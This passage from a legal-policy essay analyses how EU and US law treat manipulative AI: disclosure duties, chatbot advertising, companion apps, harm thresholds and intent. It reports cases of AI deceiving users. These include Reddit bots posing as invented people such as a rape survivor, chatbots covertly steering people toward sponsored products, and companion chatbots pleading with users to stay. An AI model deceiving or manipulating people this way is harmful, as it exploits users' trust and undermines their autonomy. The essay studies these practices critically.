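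The feed tuned to one person's mood is the least settled of the three cases. Suppose the model has learned from pauses and late-night scrolling when a viewer is low, and shows them clips that hold people in that state. The viewer can see each clip but not how it was chosen, nor the system's guess about their mood, if it makes an explicit one. The Commission regards recommendations as persuasion when they rest on transparent algorithms, user preferences and user controls. It gives tailored messages that exploit an individual's vulnerabilities as an example of manipulation. A mood-tuned feed could fall anywhere between the two, depending on what the company tells viewers and lets them change.

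The guidelines discuss a similar case, an online music service that detects listeners' emotions and recommends songs to match. The Commission places it outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm, particularly as the service avoids playing too many depressing songs. That leaves open whether detecting and matching moods is a manipulative technique. An authority judging the video feed would have to answer that question by analogy, and I expect lawyers on both sides to cite this example.

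### What companies have to disclose

Disclosure is the remedy that legislators reach for most often, and different laws require it for different kinds of hiddenness.

| What may be hidden | Main disclosure duties in the EU | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | AI Act, Article 50(1): people must learn that they are interacting with an AI system | No general duty; a false claim to be human can be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act |
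| The interest | UCPD: traders must make commercial intent clear; the DSA adds advert labels on online platforms | Section 5: an advert must be recognisable as an advert |
| The technique | AI Act, Article 50(3), for emotion recognition; DSA rules on ranking criteria | No general duty |
| The effect | None | None |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* divides it into four duties. Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks in their output. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Digital Omnibus changed only the timetable for machine-readable marks. Systems on the market before 2 August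 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough to tell people they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that "this system uses LLMs". A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

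The European Commission thinks companion chatbots, and others that deal with vulnerable people or sensitive subjects, will probably need to remind users periodically that they are talking to an AI. Providers can omit the notice only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. This exempts a coding tool sold only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot open to the public.

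The Commission says that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should reveal the hidden interest by disclosing whom it acts for, as well as that it is artificial. A court might not enforce this, because the text of Article 50(1) requires disclosure only that a person is interacting with an AI system. Recommender systems fall outside Article 50(1) because they do not converse with anyone. The duty to disclose emotion recognition would not necessarily expose their hidden techniques either, since the Act defines emotion recognition systems by their use of biometric data. The duty could cover a feed that reads a viewer's face, but not one that infers mood from what the viewer watches.

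Complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful under Article 5. The Commission accepts in its guidelines on the ban that deepfakes and chatbots may distort people's behaviour despite a notice. Some American states require similar notices from companion chatbots, alongside the rules on conduct that a later section covers.

### A hidden speaker on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write and post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They did not tell users that the comments were AI-generated. The models wrote some comments as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity,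 location and politics from their posting history. One of the researchers' prompts falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers reported in a draft paper that about 18% of personalised AI comments and 17% of generic AI comments earned a delta, compared with roughly 3% of human comments. They also reported that no user had voiced suspicion that an AI wrote the comments. The comparison with humans is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people and models to posts, and ordinary commenters vary widely in effort. The experiment is better evidence that users did not detect the AI than that the models were six times as persuasive as people.

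The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After an outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish.

An AI notice would have mattered here, though it might not elsewhere, because it would have shown readers that the biography was invented. An account of being raped carries weight only if the person telling it is a real survivor, whereas a statistic has the same value whoever quotes it.

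Article 50 did not yet apply in early 2025, and even today it might not cover a repeat of the experiment, because the Act exempts systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell AI speech from human speech, where disclosure would spoil the experiment. Research ethics and data protection law still apply to exempt systems. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the Commission's guidelines similarly exempt systems from Article 5 if they are built only to study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli.

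Human review might also remove the duty to disclose. The Commission does not require a notice where humans properly review the AI's output and send it as the main party to the conversation, and the Zurich team said that a person had checked each comment before it was posted. A marketing company that ran bots on the same forum could not use the research exemption, but it could try arguing that humans reviewed the comments. A labelling rule also may not deter someone who is willing to have a bot pose as a rape survivor.

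### Whether AI labels weaken persuasion

Labeling an argument as AI-written seems to have little effect on how people respond to it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and co-authors showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and others saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

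An older field experiment found the opposite. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo and co-authors, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not say it was a machine sold as well as proficient human staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers cut the calls short and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

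The two results are compatible. People who read a policy argument can judge it on its content, while people who receive a sales call may only want to know whether to stay on the line. Hundreds of millions of people also now choose to talk to chatbots, so being told "this is an AI" probably no longer puts them off. If so, the Luo result may reflect attitudes in 2019 more than how people respond to chatbots now. Users of companion chatbots learn even less from a notice, because they know from the start what they have downloaded.

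Joshua Krook goes further in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), arguing that notices do not stop people from forming an emotional bond with a chatbot and may even deepen their trust in it. The first claim is plausible and fits the observation that users of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, became attached to it very quickly. Krook also cites a 2020 experiment in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after it had identified itself. The evidence for deeper trust is thinner. Gallegos and co-authors found no sign that the AI label made messages more convincing, though they tested single messages and Krook is concerned with months of conversation.

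### Adverts in and around chatbot answers

Hidden interests became a practical question for chatbots in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By August, it had extended the adverts to Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It then announced a launch in 31 European countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*). Google also shows adverts in its AI search answers. Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026) reports on counts of adverts across both companies' products.

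When OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT, they appeared at the bottom of the chat as sponsored links with small pictures (Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). OpenAI labels them as sponsored and restricts them around sensitive subjects such as health, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT starts limited advertising rollout in the US*. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was also testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

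OpenAI says that adverts do not change ChatGPT's answers, and it has built the two systems separately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describe how the advertising side works:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
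2. It uses them to look up adverts with a similar meaning.
3. A specially trained language model interprets the chat, including what the user seems to want over several turns, and nominates candidates.
4. An auction helps decide which advert the user sees.

OpenAI also draws on past chats and past reactions to adverts, but says that it gives advertisers only aggregate figures, such as views and clicks. The "sponsored" label discloses that someone paid, but not that a model read the whole conversation to decide when to show the advert, or which remark prompted it.

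Under the UCPD, a trader misleads consumers if it fails to make its commercial intent clear, the intent is not apparent from the context, and the omission is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The directive's blacklist also bans undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content, and search results that conceal paid adverts or payment for a higher ranking. In the United States, under the FTC's 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, an advert that misleads people about being an advert is deceptive even if its claims about the product are all true. A clearly labelled advert card beneath a chatbot's answer should satisfy both sets of rules.

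A paid recommendation inside the answer would be different. Suppose a user asks for a quiet dishwasher and the chatbot writes three friendly paragraphs that lead towards one brand because the brand paid. Without disclosure, this would very probably break the UCPD's general rule and Section 5. Whether it also falls under the blacklist depends on whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result or as editorial content, categories that legislators wrote for pages with separate items. Even an honest company would have trouble deciding where to put the label, because the payment might have affected the choice of brand, the order of the arguments or the omission of a cheaper rival, and an omission leaves no text to label. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* makes the related point that a search page separates sponsored links from the rest, whereas a chatbot has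 a single voice.

Experiments suggest that users would seldom notice adverts in a chatbot's answers. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a sponsored article with fixed text on a news page, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. Brian Tang and co-authors later built a chatbot that worked personalised product adverts into its answers and tested it on 179 people, who struggled to detect the adverts. Once participants learned about the adverts, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive, which suggests that they had not tacitly accepted it.

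*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Francesco Salvi and co-authors, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people picked an e-book using either a conventional search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search page, 22% of people chose a sponsored book, barely more than chance would produce. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61% did. Most participants did not notice the steering, and when the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than one in ten noticed it. An explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect on choices.

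That last result is a problem for advertising law, which largely assumes that people discount claims they know are paid for. But choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people may be more guarded when choosing a mortgage. The experiment also tested persuasion within the conversation, which OpenAI says its adverts do not do, so the result shows the risk if a company began to allow it.

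In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) expects advertising to push companies to make chatbots more agreeable, more humanlike and better at drawing out intimate details, since these traits bring longer use and more valuable targeting. These traits would not appear in an advert, so an advert label would not disclose them. Goutbeek proposes restricting advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. The prediction draws largely on the history of social media, and OpenAI's separation of adverts from answers counts against it for now. But users cannot check that separation themselves, and a label on paid content is useful only if they can trust that the rest is unpaid.

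### Warnings about the technique

A notice about the technique would have to be more specific than "you are talking to an AI" and arrive at the right time. The best evidence that such notices can work is the success of the mid-conversation warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. People can use a warning of that kind at once, without having to work out for themselves what talking to an AI implies.

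However, someone has to detect the technique before anyone can warn users about it, and Akbulut and colleagues found detection hard even with a language model as the judge. The company best placed to run the detector also owns the product the warning would interrupt. Frequent warnings might also become less effective, and the Commission already worries about "banner blindness" with ordinary AI notices. For the companion chatbot's plea to stay, a warning such as "this message is trying to keep you here" would only repeat what the user can see. It might help someone who believed the chatbot was lonely, but not someone who stays despite knowing it isn't.

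A label cannot show a particular person that the influence is working on them. That would require knowing what the person would have thought or done without it, which even researchers with the full transcript cannot reliably work out. A company could publish an average, for example that customers who use its sales chatbot choose the sponsored product nearly three times as often, but most readers could reasonably assume that the chatbot had not swayed them.

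A label can therefore reveal a hidden speaker almost completely, if the operator is honest enough to use one. It can reveal a paid interest when the paid content is separate from the rest, though people may still follow the recommendation. It can expose some techniques if the warning is reliable and comes in time. It cannot show people how they have been influenced, and it does little against pressure they already recognise.

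## How much harm the law requires

A label does little for someone who recognises a companion chatbot's plea to stay and stays anyway, so that person's protection depends on how much harm the law requires. The EU's AI Act requires significant harm, EU consumer law requires no injury, and the American rule on unfair practices weighs injury against benefits.

An invented example shows how far apart these thresholds are. A companion app has 2 million daily users, and when they say goodbye, its chatbot replies that they are leaving too soon. This keeps the average user online for 4 extra minutes a day. (De Freitas and colleagues measured only about half a minute, but in a single short chat.) Nobody pays anything extra. The average user loses about 24 hours a year, which few people would call an injury, but all the users together lose about 133,000 hours every day.

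### Significant harm under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) sets two thresholds. First, the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission interprets this as substantially reducing the person's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, which is more than a minor influence. Second, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

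The Act does not define "significant". The Commission suggests five factors by analogy with other EU laws, citing two Court of Justice rulings on protected natural sites. They point in different directions for the farewell message:

- **Severity:** losing four minutes of an evening is very mild, even if some of it comes out of the user's sleep.
- **Context and cumulative effects:** the loss recurs every night, and it matters more to someone who already sleeps badly.
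- **Scale and intensity:** the message affects 2 million people, but each of them only slightly.
- **Vulnerability:** the same message would look worse in an app popular with children.
- **Duration and reversibility:** short, reversible effects count for less unless they happen often, and these happen daily.

Scale and frequency therefore count against the company. But the Commission also says that the individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". Read literally, this stops an authority from adding up 2 million trivial losses to make a significant one. Elsewhere, the Commission tells authorities to consider systemic and indirect impacts, which suggests that totals do matter. The literal reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly and because four minutes may not even pass the distortion test. The message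 is probably lawful under the AI Act, although only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A changed decision under EU consumer law

The UCPD (*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005) defines distortion in nearly the same words, except that the decision it affects must be a transactional one. The directive doesn't require any harm, and a likely distortion is enough.

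The second condition of its general test is instead that the practice must breach professional diligence, which is roughly the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader. The tests for misleading and aggressive practices do not require separate proof of such a breach.

The Court of Justice held in 2013 that even deciding to enter a shop is a transactional decision. Article 3(3) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would make clear that continuing to use a service is one too. On that reading, the user makes a transactional decision each night by staying, and it does not matter that only four minutes are at stake.

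It is harder to show that a message like "you're leaving already?" appreciably impairs anyone's ability to decide. Esposito and Ferreira argue in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* that the UCPD prohibits data-driven designs that keep people online longer than they would otherwise stay. They classify such designs as undue influence, a type of aggressive practice, and argue that the general test would prohibit them in any case.

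Esposito and Ferreira draw on research into habit formation. Anticipating a reward can motivate people more than receiving it, especially when the reward is unpredictable, so users keep returning for the next like or clip. Autoplay and infinite scroll also remove the points where they might have stopped. This account fits a video feed or a chatbot that promises one more thing before the user leaves. It fits the plea less well, because the plea offers no reward to anticipate. Esposito and Ferreira acknowledge that specialists disagree about whether to call heavy internet use an addiction. Still, the farewell message is more likely to be unlawful under the UCPD than under either of the other tests.

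### Substantial injury under the FTC Act

Congress wrote the American test into Section 5 of the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if three things are true:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The FTC could therefore count the 133,000 hours lost each day as substantial harm, though the AI Act probably excludes them. If an hour is worth $10, the users lose about $1.3 million a day, or nearly $490 million a year. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the EU's impact assessment for the DFA already includes the value of lost time in its estimate that the proposal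 could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year.

The type of injury is a bigger obstacle to proving unfairness than its size. The Federal Trade Commission's 1980 statement on unfairness is mainly about financial loss and risks to health or safety, and says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. American courts have counted the time people spent recovering money that a company wrongly took as an injury, but those rulings don't establish that time spent in a conversation the user may have enjoyed would also count.

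The company would also say that users can avoid the loss by closing the app. The FTC could reply that some sales techniques stop people from effectively making their own decisions, as the 1980 statement recognises. The company would cite the comfort that a companion gives lonely people as a benefit. But the app could give them the same comfort without pleading with them to stay, so the fair comparison is between the loss and the benefits of the plea alone.

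The FTC would probably struggle to win this case on unfairness. It might do better by arguing that the chatbot deceives users into believing that it suffers when they leave, since deception does not require proof of injury.

### If one user in a hundred becomes dependent

Now suppose that 1% of the users, or 20,000 people, have become dependent on the companion and account for half of the extra time. Each of them spends an extra 200 minutes a day in the app, while everyone else spends about two extra minutes. The average is still four minutes, so a regulator who saw only the average would not notice any difference.

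| Question | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | UCPD | FTC Act, unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen to the decision? | Appreciable impairment that leads to a different decision | Likely impairment that leads to a different transactional decision | No separate test, but consumers must be unable to avoid the injury reasonably |
| What injury is necessary? | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None | Substantial injury, actual or likely |
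| Do small losses add up? | Probably not | They do not need to | Yes, if they are the right kind of injury |
| What else matters? | Foreseeability and precautions | Professional diligence, under the general test | Benefits to consumers and competition |
| Four extra minutes each | Probably lawful | Arguably unlawful | Hard to prove unfair |
| 1% become dependent | Probably banned if the harm is serious and foreseeable | Stronger case | Much stronger case |

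The result changes most under the AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a single person and sets no minimum share of users. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It says the ban does not cover a humanlike companion that makes people more engaged but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. The invented app would have moved from this second kind of companion to the first.

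To establish dependence, an authority would look for lost sleep, neglected work or failed attempts to stop. The 200 minutes would not prove it, since people spend as long on hobbies. The company could still argue that the harm came from events in users' lives that it could not have foreseen. The next section discusses causation.

The FTC's case would be stronger on each part of its test. Damage to the health of 20,000 people is easier to call substantial, a dependent user is less able to avoid it by closing the app, and the plea has little benefit for everyone else. The UCPD would require no new element, but it would be easier to argue that the message impairs people's decisions when some of them can no longer stop using the app.

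### Banning manipulation without proof of injury

Manipulation can harm the way someone makes a decision (process harm) without leading to a bad result (outcome harm). Akbulut and colleagues explain that outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting change is against the person's interests. If a user reads a chatbot's plea to stay and leaves anyway, or stays and is better off for it, there may be process harm but no outcome harm.

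The AI Act's ban allows a good deal of process harm. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It places the chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Someone concerned about process harm would first ask whether the smokers had agreed to the techniques. The Commission takes much the same view of training exercises that trick employees with fake phishing emails.

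One argument for a stricter rule is that the law already protects some interests without proof of damage. In English law, a stranger who walks across your garden commits trespass even if they do no damage. People have at least as strong an interest in making up their own minds, and the person who interferes with it may gain even when the victim loses nothing measurable.

Significant harm is also hard to prove. The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022) defines such patterns as likely to cause detriment that may often be difficult or impossible to measure. A randomised experiment is the best way to establish that an AI system caused harm, but researchers cannot ethically expose people to significant harm to find out whether it happens. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their experiments low partly for this reason. Regulators who must prove significant harm therefore have to extrapolate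 from mild effects or wait until users have been hurt. A rule about process would let them test a model before release by counting how often it uses manipulative techniques.

Akbulut and colleagues also want to measure milder effects because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. With the farewell message, for example, no single user has much reason to complain or sue, so the company may never be held responsible for the 133,000 hours.

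However, the same study weakens the case for a rule based on counting manipulative cues, because how often the model used them did not consistently predict how many people it influenced. A regulator who counted cues might punish an ineffective chatbot and clear an effective one. Supporters of a process rule can reply that the attempt itself is wrong, just as a failed fraud is still dishonest. But then they need to explain why an attempt that influenced nobody deserves a heavy fine, and few legislators would want the AI Act's highest penalties to apply to it.

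### Ordinary advertising and lawful persuasion

A ban without an injury requirement might also cover ordinary advertising. A perfume advert appeals to feeling, a charity puts a child's face on its envelope, and a shop charges £9.99 because it looks much cheaper than £10. These methods barely engage people's judgement, but they are familiar and mostly harmless.

According to the AI Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Building on this, the European Commission holds that a system persuades lawfully only if it is accurate, is open about its objectives, and leaves people able to evaluate the information and choose freely.

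The Commission adds that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. A company can better defend its practices if it complies with other laws, for example by obtaining free and informed consent where data protection law requires it for personalised adverts. Doctors may use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or rehabilitation if they follow medical standards and obtain explicit consent.

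The perfume advert does not fit this description of lawful persuasion, because it contains almost no information about the perfume, but it is not clearly manipulation either. Much advertising falls between the two. Under the AI Act, it rarely matters where, because a perfume advert is very unlikely to cause significant harm. If legislators removed the harm requirement and changed nothing else, every company that uses AI to write emotional adverts would need to know whether they count as manipulation.

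The UCPD shows that a law can work without requiring significant harm. It has applied for nearly two decades, and perfume adverts still run. Its preamble accepts product placement, brand differentiation and incentives as legitimate, and its blacklist names practices that are always unfair. For everything else, the conditions on diligence and distortion keep many of the same practices legal as the significant harm requirement does in the AI Act. The advertising objection is therefore strong against a bare ban on non-rational influence but much weaker against a rule with conditions like these. However, one of the conditions depends on how an average consumer would react, which personalisation makes harder to establish.

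### The average consumer and a message for one person

EU law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. An authority has to judge how such a person would typically react to a practice. The test is not statistical, so the authority does not have to show that the practice misled some percentage of people. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions.

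Suppose the companion app sends its plea only after midnight, and only to users whose messages suggest they are lonely. An average user who received the plea at lunchtime would ignore it, but the app has chosen people and times for which the average user's reaction is a poor guide. The app may also phrase the plea differently each time, so the authority would have no one standard message to assess.

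Users cannot easily notice any of this. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, warns in *EU Consumer Protection* (2021) that traders control what each consumer is allowed to know when they personalise both prices and marketing. A shopper who cannot see other people's offers has nothing to compare their own with. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that companies trade profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior" and can use them to target people's weaknesses.

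Under Article 5(2) of the UCPD, the average consumer is the one whom the practice "reaches or to whom it is addressed". If a message reaches only one person, an authority could therefore take that person as the standard. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission accepts this for highly personalised practices. For the AI Act, the Commission starts from an average member of the targeted group but lets authorities examine the effect on specific individuals when the average is unhelpful, as it may be when the manipulation is personalised.

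Companies could fairly object that they cannot predict how each of 2 million people will react to a message a model wrote seconds earlier. That objection is less convincing when the company's system inferred that a user was lonely and used that inference to decide when to send them a plea.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Unlike the ban on manipulative techniques, it does not require an authority to show that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law treats these people as already less able to protect themselves. The authority must still show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely. The European Commission says that harm to children or other vulnerable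 groups may be unacceptable even if adults could be expected to bear it.

The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous climbing, a humanlike companion that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend with it, and a system that targets adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. A system that disadvantages poorer people only because its training data is biased does not automatically exploit them. That changes if the company knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and that this is likely to cause serious harm, but does nothing.

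The list of vulnerabilities is closed. The Commission says it can cover temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status, but not loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. An authority could still use Article 5(1)(a) against a companion chatbot that exploits loneliness, but it would also have to prove that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and impaired the person's decision.

In consumer law, the UCPD lists "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" as sources of vulnerability. When a practice foreseeably distorts the behaviour only of a group vulnerable in one of these ways, authorities assess it from the perspective of the group's average member. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission interprets vulnerability broadly, describing it as "dynamic and situational" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2022), which means that the same person may be vulnerable at one time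 but not another.

The proposed DFA would move the text in that direction. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the new Article 5(3) keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The phrase comes from the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues welcome it because it recognises that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

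The table gives a likely reading of the two provisions for five users of a companion app.

| User | Vulnerable under AI Act, Article 5(1)(b)? | Vulnerable under the proposed DFA, Article 5(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-year-old | Yes, by age | Yes, by age |
| An adult with an intellectual disability | Yes, by disability | Yes, by disability |
| Someone who has just lost their job | Possibly | Yes, if it is grave enough to impair their judgement |
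| Someone whose partner died last month | Probably not | Probably |
| A student who feels lonely most evenings | No | Doubtful |

The student may be the most typical user of the five. The word "gravity" suggests a crisis, but a chatbot can exploit a bad mood or ordinary boredom. Before the Commission published its text, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a broader approach, in which the standard of professional diligence would expressly prohibit exploiting "digital asymmetry" or "digital vulnerability". A court would then look less at the student's circumstances and more at the advantage the company gets over its users from its data and its control of the conversation. That would suit personalised systems better, but almost every online business has such an advantage, so courts would have to decide when a company exploits it.

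The DFA is narrower on personalisation than its preparatory work suggested. The impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the article on advertising omits it. The article on personalised pricing does protect vulnerable consumers, but only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person is vulnerable and the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm. It therefore includes a harm requirement, which most of the DFA does not.

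### Slow dependence, changed tastes and elections

All three tests work best when someone can point to a decision and an injury. Dependence on a companion chatbot may instead develop over 300 evenings, none of which did noticeable damage. The European Commission allows for this to some extent, saying that psychological harm can build up unnoticed and that its timing does not matter as long as it is reasonably likely to occur. Gradual dependence is harder to address under consumer law, which focuses on particular decisions, because the user may eventually want to stay without the chatbot pleading with them.

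When a feed changes people's preferences, it is difficult even to say what the harm is. Both EU tests compare what people decided with what they would otherwise have decided. Suppose that in January the viewer of the video feed thinks clips that break off before the ending are a waste of time, but by June enjoys them more than anything else in the app. The feed has distorted hundreds of decisions if we judge by the viewer's tastes in January, but it has supplied what the viewer likes if we judge by the viewer's tastes in June.

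The Commission's account of an informed decision supports the January view, because it includes understanding how the AI system might affect your behaviour, and the viewer never knew that the feed could change their tastes. But very few people understand how any feed might affect them, so a strict reading would make almost all scrolling uninformed. Tastes also change when someone joins a choir or moves in with a football fan, without anyone being wronged.

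In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe how a chatbot may present a narrow range of opinion as if everyone agreed, which they call a "consensus illusion", or tell users what they find comfortable. Each statement might still pass a fact-check. They argue that EU rules concentrate too much on accuracy to deal with this, or with the gradual convergence of millions of users on the same views. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much convergence takes place. Even if the convergence proved large, no single user would have an obvious injury to report.

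The same gap is clearest in elections. If a chatbot used by the whole electorate led one voter in 200 to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between them would move by one percentage point, enough to decide a close race. Yet none of those voters would have suffered physical, psychological or financial harm, and most would say they had simply changed their minds.

Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups, and the European Commission accepts that wider harm to society can compound harm to individuals, but most of the Commission's examples end in violence, discrimination or illness. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the AI Act with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It suggests that profiling people for political messages could significantly affect them without causing the significant harm that the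 AI Act requires.

The other two tests are of little help, since voting is not a transactional decision and a lost election is not a consumer injury. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which subjects them to duties such as risk management and human oversight but does not ban them. A general-purpose chatbot that acquired a political slant in training would probably fall outside that category too, because nobody intended it to influence votes.

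## Purpose, responsibility and cause when no person wrote the message

A companion chatbot can manipulate its users without anyone intending it to, and Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is unclear about whether that excuses the company. The ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. "Purposefully" suggests someone must have meant to manipulate, while "effect" suggests the result is enough. The difference rarely matters for a misleading advert, because its writer usually knew what effect the words were meant to have. It matters much more when a model generated the message and a program automatically kept it in use.

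### Whether anyone must have meant it

In its guidelines, the European Commission says the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes "implicit" objectives. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's "intended purpose", which the Act bases on the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company therefore can't defend a manipulative companion chatbot by showing that its marketing calls it a wellbeing aid.

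The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without resting or drinking water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably have expected serious harm and took no suitable precautions, even though the provider wanted people to live more healthily.

The European Commission's guidelines do not require human intent to deceive, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum. A year before the guidelines, Leiser's *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* (2024) gave a stricter reading. It interprets the European Parliament's additions to the ban as covering practices that intentionally distort behaviour, and recommends defining purposeful manipulation in terms of deliberate design choices. Under that definition, an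 authority would need evidence of what the designers intended, such as an email or a specification.

The law could require intent to cause harm, to distort behaviour or to use the technique. *Recital 29*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that providers and deployers need not intend harm. The words "or the effect" mean that they need not intend to distort behaviour either. The drafting history supports this reading, because the Commission's original proposal covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and the legislators replaced that phrase.

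That leaves the technique, where Leiser's reading is coherent. A company might deliberately use a guilt-inducing message without wanting to impair anyone's judgement, and the word "effect" would still be needed to cover that case. Recital 29 also says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors beyond the company's control, which suggests that intention matters at least sometimes.

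The grammar of Article 5(1)(a) supports the Commission's reading, though, because it describes an AI system, rather than a person, deploying techniques. Under the Act, a system can also have objectives that nobody wrote down. On this reading, "purposefully" covers techniques the system uses because they influence people, but still excludes accidents such as a stray manipulative sentence. The Commission also treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply, although the wording allows either reading.

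The Commission's position is weaker when it excuses "merely incidental" manipulation only if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Carelessness doesn't make an accident purposeful, so the Commission has in effect added a negligence test to a requirement of purpose. That may be good policy, but a company facing a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover could fairly reply that the text contains no such test.

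No enforcement action under the Act had emerged when the Future of Privacy Forum began its series on the prohibitions, so no court had chosen between the readings. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, considers the ban under-inclusive because it rests on flawed assumptions about human rationality and free will. Reading the Act to require a human purpose would narrow the ban further.

### A test that nobody read

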